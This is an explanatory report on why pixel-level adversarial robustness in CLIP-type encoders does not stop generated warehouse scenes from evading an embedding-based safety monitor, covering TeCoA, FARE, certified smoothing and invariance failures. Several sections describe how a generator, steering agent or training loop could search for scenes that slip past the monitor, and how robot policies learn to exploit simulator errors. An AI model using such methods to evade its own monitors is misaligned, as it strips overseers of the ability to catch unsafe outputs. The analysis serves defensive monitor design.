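# Why robustness to small pixel changes does not stop a generator from evading an embedding monitor

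## Background: embedding monitors, generators and evasion

An embedding monitor is an automatic check on images. A neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the monitor passes or flags the image according to where that vector falls. Developers use these monitors to check the output of generators, which are models that produce images, videos or interactive scenes from a prompt, a random latent code or an agent's actions. They can also train the encoder to be robust, so that its vectors hardly move when someone changes every pixel a little. This training gives no guarantee about how the vectors respond to larger changes. A generator can make such changes by moving objects, dimming the lights, moving the camera or composing a different scene.

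Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot in generated scenes, and its monitor must flag every scene in which a person stands in the robot's path. Flagged scenes go to a separate exercise that rewards the robot only for stopping, while unflagged scenes go to the ordinary driving exercise, which rewards it for carrying on. The target property is what the monitor is meant to catch, here a person standing in the robot's path. An evasion is a scene that has the target property, passes the monitor, and was found through search or optimisation. A scene that has the property and passes by luck is a miss but not an evasion. This target property is awkward because it depends on where the person stands. The monitor should pass a scene with a worker at a shelf two metres to the side, so an encoder that registers people but not their positions would suit it badly.

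### From image to vector

The best-known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write it as two functions: φ takes an image, ψ takes a text, and both return a vector in the same space. Training on 400 million pairs of images and texts pulled matching pairs together, so that a photograph of a forklift and the words "a photo of a forklift" end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

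cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) = ⟨φ(x), ψ(t)⟩ / (‖φ(x)‖ · ‖ψ(t)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. CLIP's vectors have several hundred dimensions, but in a two-dimensional example, an image at (3, 4) has similarity 24/25 = 0.96 to a text at (4, 3) and 0 to a text at (−4, 3). To classify an image, users of CLIP write one sentence per class and pick the class whose sentence is most similar to the image.

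An embedding holds far fewer numbers than the image it encodes, so the encoder discards most of the image. If the encoder maps a scene with a person in the path and a scene without one to the same vector, no rule that uses only the vector can tell them apart.

### Three ways to monitor an embedding

The simplest monitor measures distance to approved scenes. The warehouse company might store the embeddings of 5,000 scenes that its staff have checked, and pass a new scene if it lies close enough to its nearest stored neighbours. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar rule for choosing which synthetic images to add to a test set. For each sample, the method finds the smallest sphere that holds at least 20 neighbours. It favours batches with small spheres and little drift from real images of the same kind, so that synthetic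 night scenes lie near real night scenes and away from day scenes. The method is designed to improve a test set, and using its rule for safety is a problem because distance measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous. A person in grey overalls in a familiar aisle may lie closer to the approved scenes than an empty aisle under odd lighting.

An embedding monitor can be a classifier that learns the target property from labelled examples. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA built for its Cosmos world generators. The filter computes an embedding for every video frame with SigLIP, a CLIP-type encoder, and a small neural network assigns each embedding to one of several safe or unsafe classes. If any frame is classed as unsafe, the filter flags the whole video. The training labels came from a vision-language model, synthetic videos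 that NVIDIA made to cover rare cases, and human annotators. *SafeLens* (2026), a video guardrail, also trains a small classifier on the embeddings of a vision-language model.

Batch comparison tests whether a whole batch of scenes, rather than any single scene, resembles a reference set. *CADMA* (2026) describes the standard practice in judging generators, which is to run real and generated images through the same pretrained encoder and compute all distances and neighbourhoods among the resulting vectors. One of several measures for comparing the two sets of vectors is the Wasserstein distance, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains as how much probability mass must move and how far. Its weakness for safety work is that a few dangerous scenes barely change the result. Suppose a batch of 10,000 warehouse scenes matches the reference except for 20 scenes with a person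 in the path, each a distance of 1 from where it should be. The Wasserstein distance is then at most 20/10,000 × 1 = 0.002, which sampling noise will easily hide. Batch comparison can therefore show that a generator has drifted, but it will rarely find those 20 scenes.

Developers of training environments for language-model agents already use embeddings in much the same way, though their aim is variety. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one project that uses embeddings to remove near-duplicate scenarios and another that uses embedding similarity to measure how varied its topics are.

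### Generators of interactive worlds in 2026

A world model generates video that responds to what the user or agent does next. Google DeepMind announced its latest, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, users can change the weather, move the camera or add characters by typing while the scene runs. In one robotics experiment on the same page, a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation renders. Genie 4 is a research preview. Its sessions last a few minutes, and objects can shift or drift, especially after several complex edits. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* says a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes.

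NVIDIA's work is closer to the warehouse. *Cosmos 3* (June 2026) presents synthetic training data as the near-term use of its model, and whole training environments for robots and vehicles as the long-term use. By November, NVIDIA had turned the model into simulators that respond in real time. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), a user, a robot's control policy or an external simulator supplies the controls, and the model returns the next short chunk of video. The examples cover robot manipulation and camera movement, video that follows a simulator's spatial controls, and multi-camera driving scenes with LiDAR. NVIDIA adds that separate closed-loop tests are still needed to establish whether these simulators are useful to a policy.

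Nobody can review everything such systems generate. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind has published no frame rate for Genie 4, but its predecessor ran at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). At that rate, a two-minute session contains 2,880 frames, and a thousand sessions contain nearly three million, or 33 hours of footage. Even watching all of it would not reveal everything the scenes could show, because what appears in an interactive scene depends on where the viewer goes, and a reviewer who walks down one aisle has not seen the others.

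Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAuditBench*, measured how hard this kind of inspection is. They planted one fault, such as a floating chair or a wall that lets people through, in each of 213 tasks set in 3D worlds. Computer science PhD students with up to ten minutes per task found 83.4% of the faults, and AI auditors found between 6.6% and 42.3%. These percentages do not transfer to the warehouse, because the worlds came from conventional 3D software rather than a generative model, and a person in an aisle is probably easier to spot than a missing collision. The time budget is more relevant, since inspecting a thousand scenes at ten minutes each would take 167 hours.

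An automatic monitor is therefore appealing, but the number of frames is a problem for it too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and a single flagged frame is enough to flag the whole session. If errors were independent, it would flag about 94% of harmless two-minute sessions. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the operator would still have good reason to loosen the threshold, which would make it easier for a scene with a person in it to pass.

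### Small changes and norm balls

Much of the research on fooling image models starts from small changes to a given image. Zhao defines an adversarial example as a point x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where δ has size at most ε. This size is commonly measured by the L∞ or L2 distance. The illustrations below use an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1.

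| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance | The largest change to any single number | Every number changes by 2/255: the distance is 2/255, about 0.008 |
| L2 distance | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | The same change: 2/255 × √150,528, about 3.04 |
| Norm ball | All images within a fixed distance ε of a given image | With L∞ and ε = 2/255, a value of 0.500 may end up anywhere from 0.492 to 0.508 |
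| Adversarial example | An image in the norm ball that the model gets wrong | The right answer needs a positive score, and a change within the ball takes the score from +1.00 to −0.18 |
| Adversarial training | Training on the worst-case change within an allowed set, usually a norm ball | An image with a loss of 0.1 as it stands and 2.3 at the worst point in its ball counts as 2.3 |

Pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 150,528 numbers by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker moves every number by 2/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move lowers it by less than a hundred-thousandth, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 1.18, which takes a score of +1.00 down to −0.18. Real encoders are not linear, but Zhao gives this sum as the basic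 reason why high dimension helps the attacker.

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness by solving

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f_θ for the model and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error on image x with label y. The inner maximum is a search for the most damaging change in the ball. In practice the trainer takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimum then adjusts the model to do better on what that search found. Schlarmann and colleagues use ten such steps per image, with L∞ radii of 2/255 and 4/255, to produce robust encoders such as FARE.

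Those radii are tiny compared with the pixel changes that ordinary events in a warehouse cause. When a safety vest with pixel value 0.9 replaces a patch of floor with value 0.4, the value changes by 0.5, about 64 times the smaller radius. The image with the worker is far outside the norm ball around the image of the empty aisle. The two images differ by a semantic change, which is a change in what a scene shows or how it is shown. An evasion from a generator will therefore usually be what the literature calls an unrestricted adversarial example, a valid input that the model gets wrong, at any distance from any existing image.

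### A person, an agent or a training loop

Evasions can come from three kinds of pressure, only one of which involves someone who wants to evade the monitor. In the warehouse, that might be a contractor who earns a fee from the company for each accepted scene and finds it easier to reword prompts until a scene passes than to fix the layout. The contractor knows what the monitor is for and can plan around it.

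An agent that steers the generator may have no goal concerning the monitor. Such agents are already common. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that, between the user's inputs, Gemini "monitors and steers the scene" to keep the world coherent. In robot training, the agent is the policy being trained, and its actions determine what the generator draws next. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the distribution of generated video therefore depends on the current policy, and that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses. It also cites a project that keeps updating its simulator with the policy's rollouts, because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. A fixed monitor plausibly has the same problem. For example, if a company calibrates the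 monitor on scenes from an early policy, by the tenth week the robot could be driving into corners that none of those scenes contained.

The remaining pressure to evade the monitor comes from a training loop that rewards scenes for passing it. A policy can raise this reward by keeping people out of the robot's path, or by leaving them there in a form the monitor fails to recognise. Training reinforces whichever is easier, even if no one intends the result. Researchers have seen the same general pattern in world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and *WoVR* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to pursue successes that exist only because of simulator errors.

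Developers also already put learned checkers inside the loop. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a model to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame chunk of generated video is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. The developers trained this model on targets that combine four measures, including similarity between embeddings from the encoder DINOv3. The model looks for physical errors, which are a real problem, rather than for people in aisles. But if a safety monitor were used in the same way, the policy would learn to satisfy it too.

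### The nearest evidence

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how often an embedding monitor for generated interactive worlds misses its target when something is searching for misses. Researchers have called for similar measurements. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists the acceptance of unsafe rollouts and the detectability of attacks among the things evaluations should measure. The survey by Wang and colleagues draws on 163 works about the safety of world models, but leaves static encoders outside its main scope unless their output feeds a decision process over time.

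The Cosmos filter is the closest to the monitor in question. By the time of the 2025 paper, NVIDIA's red team had tested and annotated more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos and had probed each part of the guardrail separately, but the paper gives no miss rate for this work. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests of a later model, Cosmos-Predict 2.5, the guardrails let through robot tasks with plainly dangerous objects. That result is for the guardrails as a whole, so it cannot be attributed to the embedding classifier.

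Filters on ordinary generated images and video have been studied more, with poor results. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) found that existing guardrails failed 80% of the time across seven categories of harmful video. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed list of concepts, matched the human labels 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other two matched them 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. These figures count both misses and false alarms as errors, so they don't give a miss rate. *UnsafeBench* (2024) had already judged the image classifiers then available inadequate on 10,000 real and generated images.

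The closest evidence about search comes from image classifiers and CLIP-type encoders, because they share a design with monitors like the one in Cosmos, in which an encoder produces a vector and a simple rule acts on it. Failures carry over more reliably than successes. If an encoder gives nearly the same vector to an aisle with a person and an aisle without one, every monitor that relies on that vector has the same blind spot, whether the images are photographs or simulated warehouse scenes. A high score on photographs is much weaker evidence that a warehouse monitor will work, since that monitor has its own threshold and judges synthetic frames of scenes that an agent keeps changing. Video also shows the monitor the same person in many frames, which a test on single images does not account for. The miss rate on still images could therefore be too high or too low for the warehouse.

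## What a robust encoder covers and where that stops

A common way to harden an embedding monitor is to replace its encoder with a robust one. Most robust encoders for CLIP-type models are based on two training methods, TeCoA (2022) and FARE (2024). Both adjust the image encoder φ of a pretrained CLIP model and leave the text encoder ψ unchanged. Both protect against changes of at most ε to each pixel value. How much this protection covers depends on the training objective and on how far a typical scene change exceeds ε.

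### TeCoA: keep the image near the right sentence

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. The usual training set is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Each class k has its own sentence t_k, as in ordinary CLIP classification. For an image z whose correct class is y, the loss is

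L_TeCoA(φ, z, y) = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

The loss is low when the image's vector is closer to the right sentence than to the others. With only two sentences, similarities of 0.8 to the right one and 0.2 to the wrong one give a loss of 0.44. If a pixel change shifts them to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss rises to 0.91.

As in any adversarial training, an inner search looks for such pixel changes and an outer update adjusts the encoder to make them less harmful. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the photograph x or at a random point in the norm ball around it. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it to stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

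With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value of 0.500 can climb for four steps to 0.516, where the edge of the ball holds it. A search of ten steps has six left, in which pixels can still reverse direction as the rest of the image changes. With TeCoA's loss, the whole objective is

min over φ of Σ_i [ max over ‖z − x_i‖∞ ≤ ε of L_TeCoA(φ, z, y_i) ]

TeCoA originally used two search steps per image, ten passes through the data and a radius of 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten search steps and two passes. Even the original version raised average accuracy under attack across ImageNet and 15 other datasets by more than 31 points over plain CLIP.

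Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the loss that matter to a monitor. First, it uses only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the image vectors relative to any other sentence, such as "a person standing in front of a robot". Second, it depends only on a vector's direction, so training could triple the length of φ(x) for some images but not others without changing the loss. This would not affect a monitor that uses cosine similarity, but one that measures Euclidean distance to approved scenes could fail on harmless images.

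### FARE: keep the image near its old vector

FARE drops the labels and the sentences. Its target is the vector that the original encoder, φ_Org, gives to the unaltered image:

L_FARE(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖₂²

The inner step searches for the pixel change that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image, φ_Org(x), and the outer update reduces that distance. Because the norm ball includes x itself, the same loss also keeps the new encoder's vector for the unaltered image close to φ_Org(x). If the loss at x is at most s², every image in the ball has a vector within s of φ_Org(x), so any two images in the ball have vectors within 2s of each other. The training takes two passes over ImageNet, which use about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

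Users can therefore put FARE into a system built for CLIP without retraining the rest, though a monitor's threshold still needs checking. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any sentence changes by no more than

min( 2/‖φ_Org(x)‖, 2/‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖

If both vectors have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, the similarity can shift by up to 0.1. If a monitor flags scenes whose similarity to "a person in the aisle" is above 0.25, a scene's score could drop from 0.30 to 0.20 without any attacker, and the monitor would no longer flag it.

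FARE is designed to preserve what CLIP does on unaltered images, including its failures to tell different scenes apart. If CLIP gives an aisle with a crouching worker almost the same vector as an empty aisle, FARE's loss is lowest when the new encoder does the same.

### The 2024 results and the encoders that followed

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside LLaVA, an open model that captions images and answers questions about them by feeding CLIP's output to a language model. Each LLaVA figure below is the average of two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies, so it is not a percentage. The zero-shot figures are average accuracies on 13 datasets that the fine-tuning did not use. The last column comes from POPE, which tests whether LLaVA can tell if a named object is in an image.

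| Encoder (training radius) | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked at 4/255 | POPE, clean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 24.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 72.2 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 80.8 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 76.3 |

Plain CLIP's performance drops sharply under attack, and FARE recovers a good part of the loss. FARE also protects against a more alarming attack, which makes LLaVA print a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. In tests of six sentences on 25 images each, this attack always worked with plain CLIP and never worked with FARE trained at 4/255.

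For the warehouse company, the results on clean images matter as much as the results under attack. POPE is the test most similar to checking whether an aisle contains a person, and FARE loses eight points on it even without an attack. The loss also varies widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Rendered warehouse frames may be closer to ImageNet photographs than satellite images are, but the company would have to measure the loss on its own frames.

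By 2026, researchers had improved on these results in several ways. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE to larger encoders and added a text encoder that withstands small spelling changes. The text encoder matters where an attacker can edit the text, but a generator that makes warehouse scenes has no access to the monitor's sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combined a FARE-type loss with a second loss that keeps an attacked image near its own caption and away from other captions. They report better results than FARE under attack in classification, captioning and question answering. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the text encoder's responses near each image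 to adjust how far that image's vector may drift from the original.

The largest gain came from giving up compatibility with CLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that forcing a robust encoder to stay near CLIP's vectors limits how robust it can become. They took encoders adversarially trained on web-scale images and captions, and retrained the multimodal model around them. Under strong attacks, this beat FARE-type encoders by an average of 28 points on the captioning score and 11.7% in question-answering accuracy. Rebuilding a multimodal model takes a lot of work, but developers of a monitor that puts a small classifier on top of the encoder only have to refit the classifier. They therefore have less reason than LLaVA's developers to keep the encoder close to CLIP.

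In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks computed against the single sentence "a photo of a [label]" often fail when the image is compared with richer descriptions. Their attacks lowered the ordinary CLIP score every time, but lowered a score based on descriptions from a language model only 64.8% of the time. They therefore train on attacks that reduce an image's average similarity to many descriptions of its class, which raises average accuracy under attack by at least 3.85% over earlier methods. "Semantic" in the title refers to these descriptions. The attacker may still change the image only by some δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, so the training doesn't cover changes such as moving a person, a lamp or the camera.

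In all of these methods, the inner search during image training also stays within a norm ball, although the methods differ in training objective, text and scale, and Malik and colleagues test at radii of up to 8/255.

### Measured and certified robustness

All the robustness figures so far come from running an attack and counting the images on which it failed. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so measured robustness is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes an encoder look more robust than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 search steps when they tried to make LLaVA print chosen sentences, because the attack succeeded much less often with 500.

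Certified robustness is a proof that no change within some radius can do more than a stated amount of harm. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, give such a proof for embeddings and apply it to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They replace the encoder f with a smoothed version that adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and averages the resulting vectors. The strength of the certificate depends on how well the original encoder tolerates the noise, which they express as a score between 0 and 1:

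Ŝ(x) = ½ · (1 + average of cos(f(x + noise), f(x)))

For any image x′ within L2 distance ε of x, the smoothed vector of x′ and the original vector of x then have a cosine similarity of at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) is greater than ε/σ. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It follows that the similarity stays at or above 0.5 out to a radius of

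R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) ).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and noisy copies of a warehouse scene have an average similarity of 0.90 to the original. Then Ŝ is 0.95, and R is 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.674), or about 0.24. An attacker limited to that L2 distance could change one number in the image by 0.24, or all 150,528 of them by about 0.0006, which is less than a sixth of one brightness level out of 255. More noise would increase σ but reduce Ŝ, because the noisy copies would be less similar to the original. Xia and colleagues reduce this trade-off by adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it.

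A certificate holds against future attacks as well as known ones, but only for pixel changes no larger than R. It also doesn't show that the embedding of the original image described the scene well.

### How far a norm ball reaches

If all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image change by the full 4/255, the L2 distance from the original is 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. No image in the L∞ ball is further away. The table compares this limit with three events in the warehouse.

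| Change | Largest change to one number | Multiple of the 4/255 radius | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 4/255 | 0.016 | 1 | 6.1 |
| The lights come up and every number rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| A worker's vest, 20 × 20 pixels, covers floor that differs from it by 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.9 | 17.3 |
| The camera shifts by one pixel, and a shelf edge 100 pixels tall moves from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 38.3 | 10.4 |

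The brightness row assumes that no pixel starts above 0.9, where the increase would be cut off at the maximum value. The vest and camera rows count only changes to the pixels named.

All three events move the image outside the norm ball. The camera movement moves it furthest, though nobody would notice it, because L∞ distance measures only the largest change in any single pixel value, and a sharp edge changes some pixel values a lot wherever it moves.

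The order of the rows is a bigger problem than their size. Only the worker should change the monitor's verdict, but the image with the worker is closer to the empty aisle in L2 distance than the image with brighter lights, and closer in L∞ distance than the image from the shifted camera. An L2 ball large enough to include the lighting change would therefore also include the worker, as would an L∞ ball large enough to include the camera shift. An encoder stable over either ball would have to give the aisle with the worker nearly the same vector as the empty aisle.

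Real photographs have the same problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The L2 size of the change was 19, and random noise of that size is imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always puts an image nearer to images of its own class than to images of other classes is as hard as solving the classification task, so a company that had such a measure would already have a perfect monitor.

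### Why a chain of small steps gives no useful bound

It is tempting to extend the guarantee outwards by linking one norm ball to the next. Suppose that, for every possible image, a change of at most ε moves the embedding by at most r. Let x be the empty aisle and y the aisle with the worker, at an L∞ distance of 0.5. Between them lies a straight line of blended images:

x_k = x + (k/n) · (y − x), for k = 0, 1, …, n

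For neighbouring blends to differ by no more than ε = 4/255, n must be at least 0.5 ÷ (4/255) = 31.9, so the line needs 32 steps. Each step moves the embedding by at most r, and by the triangle inequality the whole journey moves it by at most the sum:

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₀)‖ + … + ‖φ(x₃₂) − φ(x₃₁)‖ ≤ 32r

If the monitor scales all embeddings to length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the bound rules out nothing once 32r reaches 2, at r = 0.0625. Two unit vectors 0.0625 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.998. The bound can therefore exclude positions for the worker's scene only if the encoder keeps the similarity above 0.998 under the worst change in every norm ball. If the encoder kept it only above 0.5, each step could turn the vector by up to 60 degrees, and three steps could reverse it.

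The starting assumption was also generous. TeCoA and FARE train on norm balls around photographs, but the blends on this line show a half-transparent worker, which the training images are unlikely to include. PGD may also miss the worst change within a ball, so the true r is unknown even for the photographs.

The chain can still be useful over short distances. Suppose the monitor flags a scene whose vector lies 0.3 from the nearest vector it would pass, and r is 0.05 everywhere. Any change of less than 6 × 4/255, or 0.094, then leaves the scene flagged. Raising the brightness by 0.1 takes a seventh step, so the chain no longer guarantees that the scene stays flagged.

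Even with these two limits, the embedding may move less than the bound allows. Making an aisle brighter, for example, may barely move its embedding. The bound doesn't show whether pixel robustness helps with such changes in practice, so that has to be measured.

### What a larger radius would leave open

Better training might double or triple ε, but a generator would still have ways around the monitor that don't depend on ε.

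**A newly composed scene has no original to be close to.** Tramèr and colleagues define an ordinary adversarial example as a slightly changed version of a correctly classified image from the data. This definition fits an attacker who adds noise to a given photograph. A generator that composes an aisle from a prompt has no such starting image, so there is no nearby correct verdict that robustness could extend to the scene. The company also could not approve enough scenes to have one near everything the generator might produce. Covering all possible 224 × 224 images with L∞ balls of radius 4/255 takes 32 intervals for each of the 150,528 color values in an image, or 32^150,528 balls in total, a number with more than 226,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that a generator would never produce, but even a minute fraction of them would far exceed the 5,000 scenes in the company's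 approved set.

**A useful embedding has to move when the meaning of an image changes.** An encoder that gave every image the same vector would be perfectly robust at any radius, but useless for monitoring. The vector has to move when a worker steps into the aisle, and robustness training only limits movement without ensuring that the vector moves enough to reflect such a change. This movement also helps the generator evade the monitor. Suppose a scene with a worker in the robot's path has ten settings, such as lighting, pose, clothing and the goods on the shelves, with 20 options each. That makes about ten trillion scenes, all with a worker in the robot's path. Their vectors are spread out because the scenes differ, and a search only has to find one whose vector falls where the monitor passes scenes.

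**When the monitor misses a scene, a robust encoder makes it more likely to miss similar images too.** Suppose the monitor passes an aisle with a worker in it, and the image's vector lies 0.2 inside the region that passes. If no pixel change within ε can move the vector by more than 0.1, the monitor also passes every image within ε of that one. This makes the evasion more dependable. Compression, sensor noise or a slightly different rendering might move the vector far enough for the monitor to flag the scene if the encoder is fragile, but this is less likely if it is robust. A company that rechecks passed scenes with a little added noise will therefore catch fewer of its misses after it installs the robust encoder.

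### When stability becomes blindness

Robustness training could also make things worse by teaching a model to ignore changes that matter. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its true label changes but the model's output doesn't. It is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, which changes the output but not the true label.

Ordinary training already produces this kind of error. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can be run backwards, so it loses no information about the image. Its output splits into 1,000 class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the decision. They combined the class scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores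 of the first. They also used a gradient search to find similar failures in a standard network, ResNet-152. They attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which does not train the model to use other features once a few predict the label well.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same lead authors, connected the problem to robustness. Its simplest example uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier is highly robust. But an image that a person reads as a four can become identical to a one if the strokes that distinguish them are fainter than the threshold. Similarly, a warehouse monitor made stable by discarding faint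 contrasts could miss a worker in dark overalls in a dim aisle.

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the effect. For each digit, their program found a training image of a different class, shifted and rotated it slightly to line the two up, and altered the original towards it within a fixed L∞ radius. Forty people labelled the results. At a radius of 0.4, the program changed the human label for 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit and changed the label for 88% of them.

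The robust models mostly failed to follow the change in human labels. On the successful examples at a radius of 0.3, an undefended model agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a model adversarially trained at that radius never did. Another model's developers had proved that it would keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was sound, but a change within that limit can turn one digit into another. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model matched the original labels 96% of the time, as the proof suggested, but it matched the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's new labels 12% of the time.

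These results do not carry over directly to the warehouse. The radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 19 and 26 times the 4/255 used for CLIP-type encoders, and the researchers chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models had become robust at such distances. At 4/255, an image with a worker falls in the norm ball around the empty aisle only if every pixel of the worker differs from the background by less than 0.016, so the worker would be nearly invisible. The damage could still spread beyond the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that even a model trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on alterations of 0.3 and above.

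For natural images at realistic radii, the evidence is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one ImageNet photograph, say a goose, and moved step by step towards another, say a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would change the model's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. People would call the finished pictures terriers, but the model still classified them as geese. They then measured the model's average confidence in the original class across triangles of blends between the original photograph and two such pictures. For ResNet-50, this was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.83 with adversarial training at 4/255, so the robust version was blind over a wider region. For DeiT-S, a transformer and so closer in design to most CLIP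 encoders, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59. The finished pictures also stayed further from the target photograph with both robust models than with the ordinary ones, and with the robust DeiT-S they kept visible traces of the original.

Those experiments concern a classifier's final scores. The best evidence about the embedding underneath favours robust training. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its embedding matched that of the second. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the first photograph hardly changed in appearance, so two images that looked nothing alike had nearly the same embedding, but with a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble the second. The researchers could not closely match the robust network's embedding until they allowed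 pixel changes much larger than the training radius. The effect also held for kinds of images not included in the training. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this result and state that their own argument implies nothing about a model's feature layers.

The two findings are compatible, because a classifier discards much of what the embedding contains. Which one matters more depends on how the monitor uses the embedding. A monitor that measures distance to approved scenes uses the whole embedding and may benefit from what Engstrom and colleagues found. A monitor like the one in Cosmos reduces the embedding to a few class scores, so the blind spots of classifiers are the closer comparison. Engstrom and colleagues judged whether whole images looked alike in their main features, so even their favourable result leaves a gap for the small details that matter most in the warehouse. A worker who fills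 400 of an image's 50,176 pixels is not a main feature, and images of an aisle with and without that worker can otherwise look alike.

Before it changes encoders, the company can check this on its own scenes by rendering the same aisles with and without a worker, and under two harmless lighting settings, then comparing the distances between the resulting vectors. If adding a worker moves the old encoder's vector twice as far as changing the lighting does, but moves the robust encoder's vector only as far as the lighting does, then the robust encoder has made the monitor's task harder.

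## Checking whether pixel robustness carries over to other changes

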